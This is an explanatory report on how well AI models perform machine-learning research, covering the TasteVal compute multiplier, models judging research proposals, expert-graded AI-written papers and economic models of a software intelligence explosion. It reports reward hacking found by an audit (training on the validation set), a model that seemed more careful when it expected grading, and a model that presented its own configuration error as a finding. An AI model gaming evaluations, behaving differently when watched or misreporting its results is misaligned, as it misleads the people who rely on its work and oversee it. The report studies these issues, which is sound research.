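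For comparison, 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford attempted the tasks, with at least two on each. Each was paid to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours, then worked with the same Coder and budgets as the models, without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The baseline for each task is the best expert attempt, while the models' results are averages over six attempts per task. This favors the humans, since the best of several attempts is usually better than a typical one.

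### The compute multiplier

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU-hours the expert needs / GPU-hours the model needs

The comparison requires the expert and the model to reach the same score, but two attempts rarely end with the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn use the final score of the weaker attempt. They count the weaker attempt as taking its whole budget of 40 hours, and the stronger one as taking only the hours it needed to first reach that score. If the expert ended lower and the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model ended lower and the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. A model's overall multiplier is a geometric mean over its attempts and then over the tasks.

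A multiplier of 2 means getting the same result in half the time on the same GPU, not in the same time with half as many GPUs. Time and GPUs aren't interchangeable when each round of experiments builds on the last.

The expert baseline can't distinguish between very weak models, because every attempt that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier. It also can't show how far a strong model gets beyond the expert's final score. The benchmark therefore adds two reference points, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 5.0. It compares each model with the reference closest to it in release date, then converts the result into expert units using models close enough to both references to be measured against each. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, combines a comparison with Opus 5.0 and an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts. Ratios between references varied up to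 ninefold across tasks.

### Results

The second measure in the table is the final score, which does not depend on how quickly an attempt reached it. It is scaled so that a deliberately weak submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score | Experiments proposed per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 | 24 |
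| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 | 22 |
| Best expert on each task | 1 | 1 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 | 37 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 | 44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 | 85 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model here whose whole interval lies above the experts. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between them. (Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task. Scoring everyone on the other seven changes Opus 5.5's multiplier only to 2.25.) The 40-hour limit seems to matter less. With any shorter limit of at least 10 hours, Opus 5.5's multiplier would have been between 2.0 and 2.4.

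The strongest models proposed about half as many experiments as the experts, partly because they organized the work differently. Fable 5.1 usually bundled several training runs into one experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time.

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average. The 40 GPU-hours, at $2.50 each, made up $100 of this, so its reasoning and coding cost nearly twice as much as the experiments. An expert attempt cost $9,123, most of it salary, or about as much as 32 attempts by Opus 5.5.

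Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have hurt the models' performance. Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did the whole job alone and 0.84 when it worked as a Researcher, a difference well within the margin of error. Working alone, it did about three times as many training runs but scored its work about half as often, and it was slightly more likely to act on noise in the validation score. Its model use also cost about half as much.

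### The audit for reward hacking

Models could get a high multiplier by cheating, so after each attempt an auditor based on Opus 5.5 examined the transcripts and logs for reward hacking. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every flagged submission by hand and discarded those in which they confirmed it. If an official submission was invalid, the valid one with the best validation score replaced it.

The auditor flagged no official submissions from the four strongest models in the table. Kimi K2.5 had the highest flag rate, at 10%. A third of the invalid submissions came from training on the validation set.

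Jaffe and Sherburn think the rates are low partly because they designed the prompts and tasks to discourage cheating. The hand checks removed false alarms but couldn't find cheating the auditor had missed. Fable 5.1 also seems to have expected a check. In about half of 16 attempts they reviewed, it discussed how a grader might judge a submission, and it often chose the stricter reading of the rules. It might be less careful in ordinary work.

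### Why efficiency grew faster than quality

Since the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Before that, it doubled every 14.0 months. The final score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (8.4 to 29.8), with no clear acceleration. At its recent rate, the multiplier grows 16-fold in a year, while the final score grows 1.8-fold.

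The two rates are compatible because progress slows down within an attempt. A multiplier of 2.30 corresponds to matching the best expert's final score after about 17 of the 40 hours. In the other 23 hours, Opus 5.5 raised its score to only 14% above the expert's. Fable 5.1 improved its chosen submission's test score after the 30th hour in only 43% of its attempts, and GPT-5 did so in 21%.

When scores rise this slowly, a small difference in quality can produce a large difference in the multiplier. Suppose an expert reaches 0.99 after 20 hours and ends at 1.00 after 40 hours. A model that ends at 0.99 after 40 hours has a multiplier of 20/40 = 0.5. A model that reaches 1.00 after 20 hours and ends at 1.01 has a multiplier of 40/20 = 2. The second multiplier is four times the first, although the second model's final score is only 2% higher.

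The table shows the same pattern over a wider range. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose 8.2-fold and the final score rose 1.6-fold. If that relationship continued, doubling the final score would take about a 20-fold increase in the multiplier.

Better choices can add only a limited amount to the quality of research on a fixed budget, because they act like extra experiments, and the best result improves slowly as experiments are added. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 gets about as far in 40 hours as the baseline would in 92, if the multiplier stays the same over longer attempts. In the selection formula, with independent ideas and a perfect check, testing 55 ideas instead of 24 (2.3 times as many) raises the winner's expected lead by only 17%, from 1.95σ to 2.29σ. Experiments in *TasteVal* build on each other, so the formula doesn't describe them exactly, but their returns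 diminish in a similar way.

The multiplier is still useful to a lab with many problems to solve. After matching an expert's result in 17 hours, the lab can use the remaining 23 hours on another problem, where the first few experiments will again bring large gains. The multiplier is much less useful to a lab that needs the best possible answer to one question.

### Paying for more thought

The trends above compare different models. To test what more inference compute does for a single model, Jaffe and Sherburn ran Opus 5.0 at low, medium and maximum reasoning settings. Its compute multiplier rose from 0.58 to 0.97 to 1.29, while its final score rose much less, from 0.92 to 1.07 to 1.11.

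A variant called ReAct-Super-Think made the model think even more. A Researcher can normally go idle while an experiment runs, but in this variant Opus 5.0 could not do so until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. On six of the tasks, it was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as ordinary Opus 5.0 at maximum reasoning, but cost 53% more in total. The 95% interval for the efficiency gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no benefit.

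The transcripts do show that the model worked differently. It often wrote a numerical prediction before seeing a result and listed the conditions under which it would stop a running experiment. It also searched the literature much more widely. It proposed about as many experiments as before, 23 per attempt, but cancelled 3.4 of them on average instead of 1.3.

If the 1.38 is accurate, the extra thinking cost slightly more than it saved in this setting. The model would match its ordinary final score after 29 GPU-hours instead of 40. But if an attempt's costs are spread evenly over its length, reaching that score would cost 1.53/1.38 = 1.11 times as much as an ordinary attempt.

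More expensive experiments would reverse this result. The reported cost ratios imply that an ordinary Opus 5.0 attempt costs roughly $260 and one with extra thinking costs roughly $400, including $100 for GPU time in each case. If GPU time cost twice as much, reaching the same score would cost about the same with or without extra thinking. If it cost ten times as much, extra thinking would reduce the total cost of reaching that score by about 19%. This assumes that the model needs no more thought to plan a large experiment than a small one, and that its plans are equally good.

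Even if reasoning were free, the total saving in this example could not exceed the 28% reduction in GPU time. The saving could be larger only if more reasoning kept improving the model's choices, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would.

### How well models predicted their results

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict results, using 1,173 experiments that models and experts had proposed on four of the tasks. Each forecaster read the task, the description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores. It then predicted the new validation score. The error was

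|predicted score − actual score| / average size of the earlier changes in score

The denominator is the average absolute change between consecutive experiments earlier in the same attempt, so an error of 1 is as large as the average change. Errors above 2 counted as 2.

Always predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608. Predicting the best score so far gave 0.561. To estimate how much error training noise makes unavoidable, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They calculated that a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would still have an error of 0.211.

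The best models had closed about half of the gap between 0.608 and the noise floor, for an error of about 0.41. This is only about a quarter lower than the error from predicting the best score so far. The noise floor includes only variation from training and scoring, but the Coder can also implement the same description in slightly different ways, so the real floor is probably higher and the models closer to it.

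Average error has been falling by about 0.05 per year. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate this trend and estimate that models will close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Even then, a Researcher would need repeated runs to confirm small improvements.

### Repeated runs and new ideas

Models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

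This weakness probably hurt the models' results only slightly here, because the tasks were designed to have little noise in their scores. It would matter more in pre-training research, where many useful improvements are smaller than the noise between seeds.

The models also got their results without inventing much. A language model with web search classified 540 official submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, by how new their methods were:

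- Tuned submissions followed an existing recipe, perhaps with better settings.
- Composed submissions combined published components in a new way.
- Modified submissions changed the structure of at least one published component.
- Invented submissions contained at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature.

None of the 540 submissions was Invented. Most submissions from attempts with a compute multiplier below 0.5 were Tuned, and most from more efficient attempts were Composed. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, no model had more than one Modified submission in 30. Jaffe and Sherburn also had about 1,600 experiments classified from the most efficient tenth of attempts, including failed and rejected experiments, and none of those was Invented either.

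The experts' official submissions were 20% Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified, so the experts didn't invent anything either. The result doesn't show that models are less inventive than experts. Forty hours on one GPU may be too little for either to develop a new method, or combining known methods may be the best strategy in that time.

It does mean that the rapid growth in the compute multiplier comes from searching among known methods more efficiently. In the apple-picking model, the leading agents now pick the low apples faster than experts do, but the benchmark gives no evidence about the high ones. Jaffe and Sherburn warn that progress could slow if further gains require new ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot, based on early evidence from another test, InnovationEval.

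### Hiding the metric

The tasks were also chosen to be easy to check. Every experiment fits on one H100. Scoring a submission on both the validation and test data typically takes less than ten minutes, and the validation data come from the same distribution as the test data. A researcher developing a leading model rarely has a test this fast and reliable, and often has to decide what to measure before testing anything.

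Jaffe and Sherburn removed this guide from four of the tasks to see how much the models depended on it. The new instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it was calculated, and the Researcher had no access to the validation data or scores. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057.

The multipliers therefore fell to 49% and 40% of their original values. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant (95% intervals 19–104% and 13–110%). The baseline experts had worked with the metric and might also have done worse without it, so the new multipliers probably understate how the models would compare with experts who also lacked it.

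In almost every attempt, the models responded by building their own evaluation data, so they had to create a verifier as well as candidates. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and its scores on that part often predicted the test scores poorly.

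## Research questions that have no score

When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the metric, a score still existed, and the models could try to guess how it worked. Many research questions have no score. For example, no training run can yet show whether a method for detecting deception in today's models will still work on much more capable ones, because those models don't exist. Experiments also can't measure whether a question is worth a year of someone's time. In these cases, the verifier has to be a person or a model that reads the proposal or the finished paper and gives an opinion.

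### The price and reliability of expert opinion

A quick expert reading costs about as much as a small training run. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers judge 135 research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, three for each of 45 questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

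Each researcher had about six minutes alone with each proposal, and the discussion added four minutes. With four researchers, that makes 40 minutes of expert time per proposal, or 90 hours for the whole set. At an assumed $100 an hour, each proposal cost $67 to judge, eight times the price of the 25-minute training run used earlier.

Experts are also slow to respond. The pre-training search described earlier could finish ten rounds of experiments in about four hours. If each round had to wait three days for reviews, ten rounds would take a month.

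The opinions were inconsistent. Before discussion, two researchers who scored the same pair of proposals agreed on the better one only 53% of the time. After discussion, they agreed in 49% of all 353 comparisons, and in 68% of the 65 where the first researcher reported strong confidence. A research system could adopt only proposals that someone feels sure about, but it would then have far fewer to choose from.

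Opus 4.6 had also filtered the initial set of about 80 proposals per question before anyone read them. This probably removed the weakest ones and made the rest harder to rank.

Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More reading time could fix both problems. An experiment might settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalize, but none can settle the 21% that came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

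Averaging several opinions helps if their errors are independent. Let r be the correlation between two researchers' scores, and call the average opinion of a very large group the shared view. The average of k researchers then correlates with the shared view at

√(k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r))

By the earlier conversion, 53% agreement corresponds to an r of about 0.09. One researcher's score would then correlate with the shared view at 0.31, and the average of ten researchers' scores at 0.71. But 53% agreement over 370 comparisons could also arise by chance if the researchers had no shared view, and then averaging more scores would not help.

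Finished papers are easier to judge because they contain results, but reviewers still disagree about them. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), half of the variation in scores was subjective, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. When half of the variation in a score is noise, the score correlates with the reviewers' shared view at 0.71. Ten quick readings of a proposal reach the same correlation, but reviewers can read a paper only after someone has done the research.

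### Models as judges of proposals

Baig and colleagues turned the researchers' scores into a benchmark of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher with strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the benchmark tests whether a model picks the same one. Scores from researchers outside that person's discussion matched the choice 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, which uses only the 50 pairs where the same second researcher scored both proposals, gives 83%.

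Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models at other work. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly better than chance.

More reasoning seemed to help Fable 5. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, it went from 48% to 60% when comparing two proposals and from 46% to 58% when scoring one at a time. No other model improved in both formats. However, 12 points is only about 11 pairs, and both formats used the same pairs.

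Some of the errors had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to.

That second habit is a serious problem for best-of-N if all the candidates answer the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that came from different questions, so its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Eighteen pairs is a small sample. Hiding the question is a simple, partial remedy, which raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

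### Choosing among a thousand proposals

Fable 5's accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of 0.31 with the benchmark's labels. The labels are one researcher's opinion, and 77% agreement implies that such an opinion correlates with the shared view at about 0.87. Dividing 0.31 by 0.87 gives Fable 5 a correlation of about 0.36 with the shared view. This estimate is generous because the benchmark leaves out close calls. Its margin of error runs from zero to nearly 0.7.

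The table applies the selection formula to 1,000 proposals, using 0.36 for Fable 5, 0.71 for a panel of ten researchers, and six minutes per reading.

| Method | Expert time | Gain, as measured by the shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 picks the winner | None | 1.2σ |
| Fable 5 picks ten, and the panel reads those | 10 hours | 1.9σ |
| The panel reads all 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 2.3σ |

Using Fable 5 alone to pick the best of a thousand proposals would gain about as much as having a perfect judge pick the best of five. When experiments could measure an idea's value, a screen this weak was still worth using, because running the ten proposals it ranked highest doubled the gain to 2.4σ. When a question has no score, the second stage is another set of opinions, which adds less.

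The judges' shared view can also be wrong. If its correlation with true value is κ, and the judges have no other information, every gain in the table must be multiplied by κ. At κ = 0.5, even the 1,000 hours of reading would gain only 1.2σ. Nobody knows κ for safety research, but when researchers carried out AI-written ideas that reviewers had liked, the results were often disappointing.

### Whole projects graded by experts

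Judges of research proposals see only the plan, but Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could take an open question all the way to a finished paper. In their method, called shadow evaluation, they took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, gave each question to an agent, and had researchers who wrote the original papers grade the result. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same problem.

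One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data has changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus GPU time. On the conference's six-point scale, the persona paper scored 2 (reject) and the tabular data paper scored 1 (strong reject).

The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem without help. Their first hypotheses resembled those the original authors started with, but the agents tested them on small samples of synthetic or hand-picked data and dropped them when the results were poor.

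The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap." The agents' own tests were weak verifiers with a high rate of wrong rejections. Wrong rejections are harmful when good ideas are rare, and these agents did not return to the ideas they had discarded.

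More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same ways, though it spent the whole sum in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses, which left little to test its best candidate properly.

The agents also got plenty of feedback on their drafts from AI reviewers. The reviewer built into the system never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but listed them beside minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In another form of the winner's curse, both agents gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside review tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

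Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign that models may be better at judging research than at doing it. If so, reinforcement learning against such a judge could bring quick progress. They also point out that this evidence is limited because both papers were bad. A reviewer that rejects everything would have had the same record, so the experiment doesn't show how often the AI reviewers would accept a good paper.

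Some AI models also score papers more severely than others. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models reviewed the same five AI-written papers. Gemini 4 Argon gave an average overall score of 5.4, and Muse Wonder gave 4.1. Both rated the papers strong on correctness and weak on novelty, generality and clarity. A constant difference in severity doesn't change how papers rank, but it can determine whether any of them pass a fixed cutoff.

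Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the core team also acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Newer models might do better.

Epoch AI has tested newer models on its own work, with staff grading the output against the standard they expect of a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have accepted the finding.

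In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The type of task may explain part of this. In the October tests, Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended work that involves judgment. They also note that a model may earn its 65% on the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

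Grading of this kind takes so much expert time that researchers have looked for ways to reuse experts' judgments. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes a pipeline that grades AI-written follow-ups to published papers against rubrics, or lists of specific requirements. To check the pipeline, the original authors each read three anonymous follow-ups and listed their faults. These criticisms can become new rubric items that improve the grading of every later paper, though a rubric still covers only faults that someone has already thought of.

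### Citations as a substitute

Citations are judgments that the research community has already made, and there are millions of them. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on such feedback to compare two papers and choose the better one. The model did better than strong language models on the paper's own benchmark. It also generalized to papers from later years, fields absent from its training and other community metrics.

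A model can learn to predict how researchers will receive a paper, but that reception may not track the value of the idea. Other community metrics, such as citations, can't show whether it does, because they measure reception too. A paper may collect citations because it supplies a popular dataset or because its field is crowded. An exaggerated claim, such as the twofold speedups once reported for new optimizers, gains a citation from every paper that repeats or disputes it, while a careful negative result may get very few.

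Researchers could test this directly by taking ideas whose effects have been measured under the same conditions and checking whether the better ones are cited more. No such test seems to have been published. Until one is, κ is as uncertain for citations as it is for expert opinion. κ also limits what a better judge can achieve. If citations correlate with true value at 0.3, a judge that correlates with citations at 0.8 would gain about 0.8σ from 1,000 proposals, and one that predicted citations perfectly would gain only 1.0σ.

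The same method can also train a generator to propose ideas, but those ideas may drift towards whatever the judge overrates, as in Lin and colleagues' work with forecasts. Lin and colleagues could correct the drift with new experiments, but a new idea takes years to gather citations, and an unpublished one never gets any.

### Whether judgment carries over

Models might instead learn judgment from questions with measurable outcomes and apply it to questions without them. This is plausible for at least part of the problem, because nearly a quarter of the disagreements between safety researchers were about facts, such as whether a technique would generalize. A model trained on thousands of real results might predict the answers to such questions better than people do. This training would help less with disagreements about what is important.

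There is some evidence that judgment carries over from one measurable problem to another. The system that Wen, Si and colleagues trained on published results seemed to have some skill with unpublished ideas, and records from other settings improved Opus 5's forecasts. But the small model that Mule and colleagues trained on language tasks lost its advantage in other fields. None of these studies tested a judge on questions without a measurable outcome.

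In *TasteVal*, Opus 5's experiments were about as efficient as those of the best human experts, but on the safety benchmark its judgments of proposals were close to guessing. The comparison is rough, because *TasteVal* let the model learn from its own experiments, while the safety benchmark gave it only text to read. Still, being good at improving a known score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will agree with experts about which project to start.

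Baig and colleagues suggest using their benchmark to evaluate training methods meant to improve judgment, which would be a more direct test. A developer could train a model only on measured results and check whether it then agrees with safety researchers more often. With 92 pairs, the benchmark would reliably detect only a large improvement, since going from 60% to 65% takes only about five more correct pairs.

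## What the limit means for the pace of AI progress

If AI systems took over machine-learning research, they could improve the algorithms behind AI, and the improved systems could then do the research faster. This loop needs no new chips, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same hardware. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argue that the loop could keep accelerating and produce extremely fast progress. Two things could slow it. Training a new system from scratch takes months, and improving algorithms often requires expensive experiments. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both.

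A more capable AI proposes better ideas, and more inference compute produces more of them. But if the number of chips is fixed, each chip used for inference is unavailable for experiments, so the lab can't run more large tests. The speedup then depends on how much the lab can make up for the missing tests by generating better ideas and choosing better among them.

### Two extremes and the cases in between

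The screening model used earlier covers both extremes. Suppose a lab can run ten experiments, and AI raises the number of ideas the lab screens from 1,000 to a million. If the screen's scores are unrelated to the results, the gain stays at σ·m(10), or 1.5σ, and experiments are a strict bottleneck. If the screen predicts the results perfectly, the gain rises from 3.2σ to 4.9σ and the experiments add nothing, so reasoning replaces them. With a correlation of ρ = 0.70 between scores and results, the gain rises from 3.0σ to about 4.2σ, provided the million ideas are distinct and the screen is as accurate for the best of them as for the rest.

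Economists cover the same range with a formula for how two inputs combine. Let K be experimental compute and L research labor, whether human or AI, each set to 1 today. The pace of progress relative to today's is

pace = (½·K^r + ½·L^r)^(1/r)

When r = 1, labor can fully replace compute. As r falls towards minus infinity, the pace approaches the smaller of K and L. For any r below zero, the pace can't exceed 2^(−1/r) while compute stays fixed, however much labor the lab adds.

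| r | Pace with 100 times the labor | Pace with 100,000 times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | None |

Davidson applies this formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Estimates of r for other parts of the economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, and one estimate for US manufacturing is −0.4. If AI research resembled manufacturing, an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would speed it up by a factor of less than six.

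The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute, and the ½ used here is only a convenient guess. With r at −0.4, a weight of 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to 20. A lab short of researchers today therefore has much more to gain from AI labor than one short of chips.

### The case for a binding limit

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how replaceable compute is inside AI companies. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r), so a value below 1 means there is a ceiling. Their method relies on prices, because when compute gets cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company will buy much more compute per researcher if it can substitute one for the other, but not if it needs them in fixed proportions.

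The data include 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, which means that labor replaces compute easily and there is no ceiling.

They then changed one assumption. As a company's largest models grow, an experiment near that size needs more compute too, so they replaced research compute with the number of large experiments it could pay for:

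number of experiments = x · research compute / training compute

Here x is the factor by which working at a smaller scale reduces the compute an experiment needs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

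Whitfill and Wu assume that the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ·F^λ, where F is research effort and φ falls as new ideas get harder to find. With an elasticity above 1, growth runs away if φ + λ is greater than 1, which they consider possible. With an elasticity below 1, F reaches a ceiling, and growth runs away only if φ alone is greater than 1. A fixed team of human researchers could then set it off, which they find fairly implausible.

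The data aren't enough to tell which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

The ratio is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments, defined as training that did not directly affect the weights of a released product. The paper cites similar ratios for Chinese companies and for one family of open models. If the true ratio were nine to one in every year, the elasticities would not change, because a constant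 error drops out of the calculation, but nobody has shown that the ratio was constant.

A share of 90% shows that at least one leading company valued experiments far more than additional final training, but a better researcher might have learned the same from half as many experiments.

A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress after the experiments are done. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest past improvements helped big models most, which suggests that some algorithms help only with more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the lab gets more chips. Their more hopeful explanation for the finding is that developers discovered algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling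 up, and would look for others if compute stopped growing.

### The case against

Davidson mainly objects to using ordinary economic estimates. These typically come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied by a factor of about two, while AI could multiply research labor many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that raising every colleague from the level of the median employee to that of the best would speed up progress sixfold.

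Davidson also argues that compute is the wrong input to hold fixed, because when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability on the same chips. A skeptic can reply that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that a lab can still run only the same number of those. He answers that the world's capacity for such experiments fell over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

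That answer is weaker than it looks if much of the measured improvement came from changes that help more at larger scale. Such changes would appear as faster algorithmic progress each time a developer trained a larger model, even if developers were running fewer large experiments.

His most persuasive point is that abundant research labor could get more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping the bad ones early. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. As the table shows, the exact value within that range matters little at first. With 100 times the labor, research is 6 times as fast if r is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if r is 0. With 100,000 times the labor, those figures rise to 20 and 316.

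Davidson still gives only a 10–40% chance of a dramatic outcome, which he defines as a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year without new hardware. Davidson and Houlden set a lower threshold in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* They think a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

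Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, make a related claim in a later forecasting model. According to Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, the claim is that strong returns to inference could keep AI research accelerating even when experimental compute is what limits it. The extra inference would be used to analyze finished experiments, predict the results of new ones and form better hypotheses.

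In Whitfill and Wu's terms, this is the claim that x won't stay constant. If better judgment lets a lab learn as much from half the compute, x doubles, and progress can speed up even if labor and experiments are perfect complements. The disagreement is then about how fast x can grow and for how long. Small runs already rank datasets well, but they have been much less reliable for optimizers and for changes that help only at large scale.

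### Putting the *TasteVal* trend into two models

*TasteVal*'s compute multiplier is a measure of this kind, so Jaffe and Sherburn tried it in two existing models. Both use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 ECI points, compared with every 15.7 points before. Jaffe and Sherburn call the results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

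In the AI Futures Model, a taste-only singularity occurs when each doubling of AI's contribution to research comes sooner than the last because of improving research taste alone. This happened in 51% of simulations with Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, under which taste doubles about every 8 ECI points, and in 88% when taste doubled every 4.6 points instead. The same change moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028.

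Three assumptions carry this result:

- The recent trend continues for as long as the model needs it.
- Skills that the benchmark doesn't measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve equally fast.
- The multiplier grows as fast in research on the largest models as it does on tasks that fit on one GPU and take minutes to score.

The last assumption is about the rate of growth, so it could hold even if models are much worse at large-scale research than at the benchmark. In the small test with a hidden metric, both models' multipliers fell by similar proportions, so the test gave no sign of a slower trend.

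The trend is also uncertain. Its 95% interval, 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, includes Kokotajlo's original figure of about 8, so the benchmark results are compatible with leaving the model almost unchanged.

The other model comes from Cunningham and colleagues. They ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more people or chips, and multiply three quantities:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

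They estimate the return to research as 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so the gain in research effort must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per ECI point. For comparison, they used the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic staff reported from using Claude, which they consider very likely an overestimate. Spread over the 16 ECI points that the models had gained since February 2025, this is about 9% per point. That is below the threshold, though they think the figure is rising.

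The threshold is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency is growing tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort only tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough to meet it.

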